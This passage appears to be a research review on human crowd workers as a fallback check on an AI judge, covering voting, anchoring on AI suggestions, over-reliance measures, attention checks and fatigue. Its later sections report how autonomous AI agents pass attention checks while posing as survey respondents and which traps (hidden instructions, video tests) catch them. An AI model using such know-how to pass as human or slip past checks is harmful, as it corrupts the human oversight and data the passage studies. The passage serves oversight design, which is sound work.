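| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

More votes make the crowd more reliable on the leaflet, but on the drugs they make a wrong answer more likely, and one pharmacist would be more useful than nine lay workers. On the blunt reply, extra votes only give a better estimate of how readers split. The company has to decide its own policy there, and a majority label would hide that half of readers disagree.

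In the study by Shi and colleagues, replacing one unaided rater with a vote of three raised accuracy from 71% to 80% on FACTS, where the evidence was online, but left it at 38% on Diff-Aware. Both kinds of AI help raised the crowd's accuracy on Diff-Aware by more than 30 points, so the raters probably lacked knowledge. On Attune, where the right answer was one user's preference, accuracy went from 47% to 46%, no better than tossing a coin. The raters also saw less of the conversation than the user had, so differences in taste may not fully explain the result.

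Voting can still help with expert questions that have many possible answers, because the wrong votes are split among several answers and the right one can win with less than half the votes. Xu and colleagues found that voting raised lay raters' accuracy from 38% to 44% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AI scored 68%, so even with voting the crowd wasn't a useful check.

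### Trained annotators and experts

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares ways to label which of two chatbot replies is better. It reports how often each method matched a set of reference labels, with separate results for objective questions, such as whether code works, and subjective ones. In the table, LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

| Method | Objective | Subjective |
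|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLM with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLM with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The retrieved examples were similar pairs that people had already labelled. It is unclear how much of the work people did in the bottom row, because the paper also calls the method "human-guided LLM curation" and the LLM may have given the final label.

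The reference labels came from the project's in-house annotators, who could use search engines and chatbots but had to make the final judgment themselves. This put people without those tools at a disadvantage in matching the labels. The retrieved examples also came from the reference collection, which may have contained pairs very similar to those being tested. So the 12-point gap on objective questions doesn't mean that people with AI tools are 12 points more accurate.

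Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem by training reward models on the annotators' labels and testing them on outside benchmarks. The starting model had an average score of 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised it to 71.4. When annotators also had notes on what the user wanted, the score was 72.1, and when they had search and AI tools as well, it reached 74.2. Tools seem to produce better labels, at least from a small trained team. In a fallback layer, though, a chatbot's help could make workers less independent.

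There is much less evidence on how crowds compare with experts. The closest evidence comes from the fact-checking study, where trained raters provided the reference labels. A single Prolific rater agreed with those labels on 75% of sentences in the first round and 83% in the last, so practice closed some of the gap. But the trained raters specialized in fact-checking, not in medicine or law, and the study doesn't report how often a single trained rater would have matched the panel's labels.

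None of these studies had lay workers and subject experts judge the same escalated safety cases. Xu and colleagues warn that their results could be very different with experts, particularly on the science and academic questions. Sending a drug-interaction case to a pharmacist is reasonable, but these studies don't show how many more errors the pharmacist would catch or whether that would justify the pharmacist's higher pay.

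### Whether stronger models leave people less to correct

Stronger models have probably narrowed the range of cases where a lay crowd adds anything. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks, looking for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a benchmark because AI already did too well. On one that involves detecting hidden backdoors in code, the test model scored 95.8%. The crowd was right and Sonnet wrong in 12.7% of cases, but the tasks were chosen because they were hard for AI, so that share would probably be lower in an ordinary mix of cases.

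The same study compared the crowd's answers with those of a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and the two larger models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On SafeAgent, the crowd was right and Qwen was wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 10% for Sonnet and 7% for Gemini. On SHADE-Arena, the shares were 20%, 16% and 12%. The raters' answers were the same in each comparison, so the differences come entirely from the models. Newer models have since overtaken both Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the shares may now be even lower.

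The crowd was less accurate than Gemini overall, but it corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. The case-by-case correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's results and the unaided crowd's.

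## Whether to show workers the AI's answer

The crowd is worth paying partly because its errors differ from the AI's, and they differ less once workers have seen the AI's answer. In the painkiller case, where the AI judge picked "acceptable" with a confidence of 0.58, the designer of the task page has roughly four options:

| What the page shows | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | The question, the chatbot's reply and the policy |
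| Evidence only | The same, plus a passage on children's doses that the AI found |
| The AI's label | "Acceptable" |
| The label with its explanation and confidence | "Acceptable", a paragraph of reasoning, and 58% |

The page can show workers the AI's material before they answer, or afterwards with a chance to revise. It can also show that the AI was unsure without revealing the AI's label.

### How a suggestion changes a judgment

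Anchoring means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting it too little. It can affect even a worker who reads the whole case carefully, because the worker may look mainly for reasons why the AI's suggestion of "acceptable" could be right. Labels then shift toward the suggestion, most of all when workers are unsure, even though workers spend as long as before. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people on Prolific looked for animals in wildlife photographs. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their agreement with it by about 12 percentage points when they had low confidence in their own answers, and by less than 5 when they had high confidence.

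The AI's suggestion also saves effort if workers adopt it without checking it, a habit called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip the check most often when they are under heavy mental load. If workers accept suggestions to save effort, they should finish faster when they see one, and accept more of them when disagreeing takes extra work.

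The third mechanism is blame. A worker who approves the AI's label can blame the AI if the label is wrong, while one who overturns it cannot. Workers should then accept the AI's label more often when managers punish wrong overrides more than wrong approvals, even if their private first answers stay the same. The main labelling experiments did not vary these penalties, so it is unclear how much blame matters to crowd workers.

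### Labels that move toward the model's

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how AI suggestions affect workers' labels on a subjective task. Prolific workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "family and friends" as a reason for a health decision. Five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it. Schroeder and colleagues report 350 workers and 7,000 annotations in the published abstract, but 410 workers in another version of the paper.

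Each worker saw one of four versions of the page. One had no suggestions, one listed "suggested tags" under the excerpt, one said the tags came from AI, and one had the AI's choices already highlighted. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. The researchers repeated the "suggested tags" version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and again with conversations from Boston.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for workers who saw none, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed the simple comprehension questions about as often as the others, so their answers to those questions would not have indicated how much their labels had changed.

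| Measure on the New York excerpts | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five workers gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score with the crowd's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The score in the last row is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The 0.79 comes from the version with the plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the answer key changed. Llama's score rose for the same reason, from 0.44 to 0.79.

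The suggestions also changed what readers would conclude about the community from the labels. Without the suggestions, the crowd found "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for health decisions. With GPT-4's list, the crowd found it in 19. A health department reading the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics.

Some of the shift may have been an improvement, since GPT-4 could have applied the definitions more consistently than the workers did. The experiment can't show whether it was, because the only labels available for comparison came from the unaided crowd. A company that shows workers suggestions and then uses their labels to grade its AI judge has the same problem. It also can't treat agreement among its workers as a sign of quality, because showing five people the same list makes them agree more.

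Given how long workers took, the results look more like anchoring than an attempt to save effort. Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference. This is only weak evidence that they weren't following the tags to avoid blame, because nobody was going to hold them responsible for a wrong tag.

### Which wrong suggestions workers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Prolific workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with right answers. On each page, workers saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone checked ten tables, and the last seven counted toward the results. The suggestions were wrong on four of those seven, which makes this "AI" about as unreliable as a real one might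 be on the cases it escalates.

Workers caught some types of error much more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. When spotting the error required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they rejected only 31%. Escalated cases probably resemble this last type more than they resemble wrong digits.

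The study had no group that worked without the suggestions, so we can't attribute all of the other 69% to them. Some tables were hard. On one, the right answer was to approve the suggestion, but recognising that it was technically correct took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers got it right.

The study also randomly varied three features of the task:

- Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the rest, and a regression with further controls found no difference.
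- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished in the most accurate tenth. It made no meaningful difference.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, which had no clear effect on the later answers.

The first result is what we would expect if workers try to save effort. Many review pages ask for a written reason only when the worker overrules the AI, which probably discourages workers from overruling it. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. Asking for a reason with every answer would also make agreeing and overruling equally laborious, but it would cost more.

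Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Some workers answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. The more sceptical half were more accurate and let fewer errors through, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the less sceptical half, so an ordinary Prolific crowd may lean toward trusting the AI. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, and a crowd made up only of sceptics would reject more correct suggestions as well as correct more errors.

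### Calculating over-reliance

To measure over-reliance, a company needs to know what the worker would have answered alone, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues. The standard procedure, used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), is to collect a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then collect a final answer.

Suppose workers judge 100 escalated cases with two possible labels. The AI is right on 60, and workers' first answers are right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right.

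| AI's label | Worker's first answer | Cases | Switched to the AI's label | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 42 | – | 42 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 6 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | – | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 12 | 70 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of cases in which the worker gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, out of all the cases in which that could happen:

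over-reliance = 6 / 28 ≈ 21%

When the AI's advice was correct, workers took it in 6 of 18 cases, or 33%. These rates are realistic. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

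In the example, workers' accuracy stays at 70% after they see the AI's advice, but their correction rate falls from 70% (28 of 40) to 55% (22 of 40) and their spoiling rate falls from 30% to 20%. They now agree with the AI on 66 cases instead of 54, so the company's human labels contain less information that the AI didn't already supply.

A company that keeps only the final answers would see that workers gave the AI's wrong label in 18 of 40 cases, or 45%. This overstates the influence of the suggestion, because 12 of those workers had already made the same mistake on their own. Without the first answers, the company needs to compare these workers with a separate group that never sees the AI's label.

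### Telling workers that the AI was unsure

In their wildlife experiment, Bondi and colleagues tested this on photographs that an AI had been unsure about and had escalated. Each of 198 workers judged 80 photographs, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI's prediction was right on exactly half. With each photograph, workers saw the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred to a person, both, or neither.

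Workers were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that workers took the message as a sign that the photograph was hard and concentrated more. But the message appeared with only half of the photographs, and workers might stop noticing it if it appeared on every case in a queue.

Showing workers the AI's prediction lowered their overall accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, clearly worse than guessing, while workers in the other conditions were right about 50% of the time.

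Clinicians reacted less well to being told that an AI had deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each of three possible causes, and an AI offered a separate prediction for each. For one group, the page withheld the AI's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and said that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction.

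| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. They may have read a missing prediction as a mild "no", or the causes with visible predictions may have drawn their attention away from the others. Tiredness may also have contributed, because all clinicians did the cases without AI first. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

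The problem could easily arise in a fallback layer. If a worker checks a chatbot's reply for threats, medical errors and private data, and the AI judge has filled in two of the three boxes, the worker may think the empty one is less important. Putting the uncertain question on its own page would be safer, though neither study tested this.

### Evidence, explanations and prompts to think

Adding an explanation to the AI's label does not reliably help workers spot its mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Across five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. An explanation that quotes the exact line of a medicine leaflet makes checking that easy, but three paragraphs on why a joke isn't offensive probably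 don't.

Showing workers evidence without a verdict is more promising, as the quotes in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment suggested, but the choice of evidence matters. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out features of a text that an existing recommendation had missed. They had 232 Prolific workers decide whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of a large and varied group of annotators. Every page showed a recommendation based on the labels of one demographic group.

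| What the page added to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.8% |
| Another AI's direct prediction of the answer | 48.2% |
| Features chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Features that the recommendation had missed | 60.9% |

In theory, the direct prediction carried the most useful information, but it didn't help workers. The features that did help came from a model trained on conversations with known majority labels, so a company would need such labels to copy the method. An AI that chooses what workers look at still influences them, even if it never states a conclusion.

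Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make workers think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by withholding part of it or asking workers to commit to their own answer first. According to *AI Watchdog*, these reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but they don't always work. Three failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent.

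*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such devices on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. The device that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental load, but participants thought a different one was more helpful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people tend to give lower ratings to designs that make them deliberate. A company that chooses its review page by asking workers which one they like may well miss the one that best reduces over-reliance.

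### Who answers first

The simplest way to limit anchoring is to ask for the worker's answer before showing the AI's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews studies in which this order reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, though another study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders. Experts who answer first also tend to ignore the AI even when it is more accurate than they are. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether its opinion came first or second.

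A worker's own first answer can also become an anchor. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate and a confidence level, but leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or makes people cling to their own mistakes. The low switching rates that Berger and colleagues found suggest that people cling to their first answers. An over-reliance rate measured after people have given their own answer may therefore underestimate over-reliance among workers who see the AI's label from the start.

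For oversight, a worker sticking to their first answer does less damage than anchoring on the AI's, because the first answer still comes from a person. If the company stores that answer separately, it has an independent label whatever the worker does next, unless the worker has privately consulted another chatbot. Asking for a first answer adds little work, since most of the work is in reading the case.

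### When a suggestion is worth showing

AI suggestions can save time and raise accuracy in the right conditions. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts adopted 60% of the items an AI had extracted for them and finished the extraction in 25% less time. Copying details out of a document is slow, and checking them is often quick. But choosing between "acceptable" and "unsafe" takes one click, so a suggestion saves time there only if the worker skips the reading.

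Whether a suggestion raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, p the worker's own accuracy, h the rate at which workers switch to right advice, and f the over-reliance rate. With two labels, and if workers never abandon an answer that the AI shares,

change in accuracy = a(1 − p)h − (1 − a)pf

With p = 0.7 and the switching rates from the table of 100 cases, workers' accuracy rises by 7.5 points when the AI is right on 90% of cases, stays the same when it is right on 60%, and falls by 5 points when it is right on 40%. The gain is largest when the company needs it least, because workers with help reach only 77.5%, well below the 90% the AI scores alone.

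How often the AI must be right for its suggestions to help varies between tasks. In the wildlife experiment, seeing the prediction raised workers' accuracy by 5.1 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right on about 63% of cases for suggestions to help overall. It was right on only 58% of the photographs it deferred. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, so the threshold is near 50%. AI judges were right on 60.5% of their uncertain cases in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment and 37.7% in the mixed set of hard questions, so showing workers their answers on such cases would be anywhere from slightly useful to harmful.

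Showing workers the AI's answer has another disadvantage in escalated cases. In the wildlife experiment, workers who didn't see the AI's prediction were right on 66% of the photographs it got right and about half of those it got wrong. Most workers already agreed with the AI when it was right, so they had little to gain from seeing its answer. Many were unsure when it was wrong, and unsure workers were the most likely to follow its suggestion.

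The company can also use the AI's answer without showing it to anyone. Berger and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a label when one unaided person and the AI agree, and otherwise asks a second unaided person to decide. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But the AI was right on 77% of those cases overall. Where it was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone, because the rule accepted the wrong label if even one person made the same mistake as the AI.

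## Keeping workers attentive: checks, fatigue and rare cases

Hiding the AI's answer protects a worker's judgment only if the worker reads the case. Suppose workers are right on 70% of the escalated cases and the AI judge on 60%, so asking workers adds 10 percentage points of accuracy. If they guess between the two labels on one case in five without reading it, their accuracy drops to 66% and the gain to 6 points. Their agreement rate with the AI would fall only from 54% to 53%, so the company needs another way to detect lapses.

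### What each check can show

Companies use five main kinds of check, including attention checks and gold questions. An attention check is an item whose only purpose is to show whether the worker is reading, and its simplest form is the instructed response. A gold question is a real task item whose right answer the company already knows.

| Check | Example in a moderation queue | What a pass leaves open |
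|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | "Choose the option furthest to the left" | Whether the worker reads real cases as closely |
| Comprehension question | "Whose dose was the user asking about?" | Whether the worker then applied the policy correctly |
| Gold question | A reply that a pharmacist has already labelled "unsafe" | Whether the worker does as well on less clear-cut cases |
| Response time | A long conversation labelled in two seconds | Whether a slower worker was reading |
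| Repeated item | The same reply again, forty cases later | Whether the consistent answer is right |

Instructed-response checks, which tell workers which answer to pick, are easy to write. The *data quality hub*, a website that tracks such checks across survey platforms, counts people as attentive if they pick the leftmost or rightmost option as instructed. But these items look nothing like a chatbot's reply, so experienced workers can probably learn to spot them and skim the rest.

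Comprehension questions are closer to the real work, but they test reading rather than judgment. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the questions gave no indication of how much the suggested tags had changed workers' labels.

Response time helps catch workers who answer too fast to have read the case, but it isn't useful for much else. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowd workers and experts tried to spot fake profiles on social networks. Chinese experts were faster and more accurate than Chinese crowd workers, while on Facebook the experts were more accurate but slower than the crowd workers. A slow worker may be thinking hard, taking a break or waiting for a chatbot to reply.

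Showing workers the same item twice catches those who click at random, because someone guessing between two labels will contradict themselves half the time. It doesn't catch someone who always presses "acceptable", since their answers never change. An honest worker may also change their mind about a borderline case, so a few contradictions on hard items are weak evidence of carelessness.

Gold questions measure accuracy directly, but it takes a lot of them. A worker who gets 14 out of 20 right has a score of 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With 80 questions the margin is still about 10 points. It takes fewer questions to identify someone who is purely guessing. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 users of a medical labelling app, DiagnosUs, sort pictures of skin into melanomas and harmless moles, in blocks of 80. For each block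 he calculated

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of melanomas that the person called melanoma, and the false-alarm rate is the share of moles they called melanoma. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of about zero. Wolfe's main analysis excluded blocks with a d′ below 0.5. About 0.6% of guessed blocks would pass that cutoff, compared with more than 2% for a cutoff of 0.4.

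Gold questions can also overstate workers' accuracy on escalated cases. Companies will tend to pick questions on which experts agree, while the AI judge escalates many cases on which experts might disagree. Drawing the gold questions from the escalation queue solves this, but someone qualified then has to decide the correct answer to each one.

None of these checks shows why a worker failed. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman which found that apparent bots on survey sites were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Such a worker may be paying close attention and still fail, and reminders to concentrate won't help.

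### How many checks it takes

Suppose a worker lapses on a share q of items and fails any check that falls during a lapse. The chance of passing all n checks is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 20%, the worker passes all four of four checks 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. The company needs 14 checks to catch this worker with at least 95% probability, because the chance of passing every check is 5.5% with 13 checks and 4.4% with 14.

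That assumes a check catches every lapse. If the checks are gold questions with two labels, a worker who isn't reading will get half of them right, and the company needs 29 checks. Careful workers also make occasional mistakes.

| Number of checks | Lapses on 20%, always fails when lapsing | Lapses on 20%, guesses half right | Careful worker who slips on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% pass all | 73% pass all | 94% pass all |
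| 4 | 41% | 66% | 92% |
| 14 | 4% | 23% | 75% |
| 29 | under 1% | 5% | 56% |

A company that uses 14 checks and drops anyone who fails one will lose a quarter of its careful workers. If it waits for a second failure, it loses only 3% of them over the same 14 checks, but it then needs 22 checks to be as likely to catch a worker who lapses 20% of the time.

Most studies use far fewer than 14 attention checks. In their work on hard questions from nine benchmarks, Xu and colleagues used three and apparently excluded anyone who failed one. About half of the workers who lapse on a fifth of items would have passed all three. Participants answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, so 14 checks would have nearly doubled the number of items. Xu and colleagues also required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier Prolific work, reviewed submissions by hand and disabled copying and pasting,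 which presumably removed some careless workers that the checks missed.

A single check is even harder to interpret. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) asked people on Prolific to work out what a hidden contract clause said, and removed 34 of 499 respondents (7%) for failing an attention check. Those 34 may never have read anything, in which case removing them improved the data. Or every respondent may have lapsed on 7% of items, and the 34 happened to lapse on the check. In that case, the remaining 465 were no more attentive than the full group.

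One way around the shortage of checks is to do most of the checking beforehand. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting broadly for a baseline study and then inviting only the people who did well to the main one. A vendor with a contractor pool can also combine each worker's results on gold questions over several weeks. Two questions a day gives 14 in seven working days, but a worker who was attentive at the start may have stopped reading by then.

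### Checks against AI

Attention checks depend on people getting bored, and software doesn't get bored. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an autonomous agent (software that completes a whole task without human involvement) answered 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and got 18 of the 20 checks right every time. The checks included instructed responses, reading comprehension, a reasoning question and promises to pay attention.

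Westwood also tried questions designed to expose AI. One told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. Others set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as writing code in an old programming language, and the agent declined 97.7% of these. But it got 74.8% of questions on American state capitals right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

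A very high score on quality checks can therefore be a sign that a respondent is a chatbot. Gordon, who ran a study for Prolific on AI in surveys, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all of the study's quality measures. He considers poor human data a bigger problem than AI agents. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, pointed out to Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers use its authenticity checker. They disagree mainly about how common AI agents are, but both sides' results suggest that ordinary quality checks won't find them.

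These were surveys, where most questions have no right answer. In a fallback layer, an agent would pass gold questions about as often as its model gets them right. If its model resembles the AI judge, it will do well on gold questions that are easy for the judge and repeat the judge's mistakes on the escalated cases. The company would then be paying for a second set of the judge's answers, and the attention checks would not reveal it.

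Technical traps work somewhat better. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each take the same survey 40 times, with several checks built into the page. Three agents used freely downloadable models and software, two combined such software with a commercial model, and four were commercial products. The table shows how often selected checks caught them.

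| Check | Three open agents | Two mixed agents | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden from human readers | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A checkbox hidden from human readers | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| A log of attempts to paste text | 0% | 0% | 100% for two, 0% for two |
| Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how human a session looks | 8–30% | 0% | 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% |
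| A question about a picture resembling a visual illusion | 8–43% | 0–23% | 0–25% |

All nine agents failed at least one check, but each failed a different combination, and no check reliably caught them all. For five agents, the hidden instruction worked in only one of its three placements. Cloudflare, a service that detects automated traffic, caught none of the agents. Asking respondents whether they had used AI didn't help much, since only one agent regularly admitted it, and it did so in 40% of its runs.

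Open-text answers separated the agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues asked for five words or phrases that people associate with AI and a short explanation of how much they knew about it. They converted the answers into numbers that represent meaning, then measured how far each agent's average was from the average of 3,242 people on Prolific. Every agent was far from the human average, and much further on text than on timing or ratings. The median distance for text was 21.1 for the open agents, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial ones. On timing, the open agents were closer to people than the commercial ones were.

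These distances compare averages, so a company can't use them to work out how often it could pick out a single agent from a single answer. Rilla and colleagues also used only one survey and did not tune the agents to get past the checks, as a determined cheat would. Workers in an escalation queue mostly click on labels, so the company would have to ask for a short reason with each answer to get any text to analyse.

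Text from elsewhere in the task is a weaker substitute. Arbel and Hoffman invited comments at the end of their contract survey, and a detection program, Pangram, classified all 456 as written by humans. But only about half of the respondents left a comment, and someone could easily have a chatbot read the contract and then type their own comment.

### A check that needs eyes

The most encouraging result comes from a video test by Celebi and colleagues, who asked people to type four numbers that appeared one after another in a short clip. According to Arbel and Hoffman, 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of 240 runs by AI agents.

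How useful this is depends on how many agents there are. For 1,000 people and agents together, those rates imply:

| Agents among the 1,000 | Agents stopped | People stopped | Agents that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 83 | 18 | 17 |

If AI agents make up 1% of a panel, most of those who fail a video check are human. That share is realistic for a good panel, since *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reported detection rates of 1% or less on every platform it tested except Mechanical Turk. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at a worker's other answers, but hardly a reason to dismiss the worker.

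The 17% will probably rise, because agents have improved since the March 2026 study and Westwood had already built his 2025 agent to take in video questions. A company that relies on the check should retest it against current agents every few months.

The check also covers only one of the two ways AI can replace a worker's judgment. It can show that someone was watching the screen when the clip played, but not whether that person pasted the next forty cases into a chatbot. A worker who does this will pass every test of being human. Disabling copy and paste slows the worker down, but they can get around it with a phone camera.

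### Accuracy over a long session

The evidence on whether crowd workers get worse over a session is mixed. In *Social Turing Tests*, both experts and crowd workers sped up as they went through the profiles. The experts stayed just as accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that crowd workers remained consistent throughout their time on a task.

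The kind of job may explain some of the difference. Research on fatigue often involves people who can't leave, such as air force crews whose thinking and physical condition steadily worsened during long mandatory shifts. As *A Glimpse Far into the Future* points out, crowd work is usually voluntary, and workers who feel tired or bored can take a break or switch tasks. A contractor with a manager and a quota has less freedom, and may be more like the air force crews than like workers on an open marketplace. Letting workers choose their own breaks isn't a complete solution, though. The same paper cites earlier work in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and did worse after returning.

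There seems to be little direct evidence on how long shifts should be for people who label or moderate AI output, or how often they should take breaks. A company will mostly have to measure this itself. Comparing the accuracy of people who do more work with that of people who do less can mislead, because more accurate people may choose to do more. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, where people sorted pictures of skin lesions, more accurate people also tended to make more decisions. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the number of decisions was 0.67 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images. The average person was right on 42% of the training images, but 61% of all decisions on them were right, because the more accurate people made more of them.

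A crew's average accuracy can rise even as every remaining worker gets worse, if the weaker workers leave. Suppose half the crew starts at 80% accuracy and half at 60%. If the weaker half leaves after an hour and the rest slip to 75%, the average rises from 70% to 75%. To see the decline, the company has to compare the same workers early and late in their shifts, using gold questions of similar difficulty. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, it needs roughly 1,100 gold answers from each period. Fifty workers can supply that with 22 answers each, but a manager could not detect such a drop in one person within a day.

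### When the thing to find is rare

Alert, rested workers can still miss things that rarely appear. This is called the low-prevalence effect. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists know the effect from airport baggage screening and radiology. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians reading mammograms found cancers when half of the cases contained one, but missed the same cancers when only 1% did. Prevalence was not the only difference, since the 50% condition was clearly a laboratory exercise and the 1% condition looked like ordinary work with real patients. But if anything, clinicians should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

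Crowds show the effect as well, and voting doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. As with the false claim about two drugs, extra votes can't help when most voters are wrong. If each of three voters finds a cancerous cell with probability p, the chance that a majority finds it is

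p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each voter has a 48.9% chance of recognizing a cancerous case, a majority vote of three misses 51.7% of these cases and a majority vote of seven misses about 52.4%. The company pays for seven votes and gets no improvement, because the voters share a reluctance to say "cancerous" and their errors don't cancel out.

What workers know about the mix of cases seems to matter a lot. In Wolfe's study of skin images, some blocks contained 20% melanomas and others 50%. When the app told people after each image whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to say "melanoma" in the 20% blocks and missed more. Without this feedback, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, though not significantly. Other experiments have found a real reversal. When Levari and colleagues showed people fewer and fewer blue dots, the participants started calling purplish dots blue.

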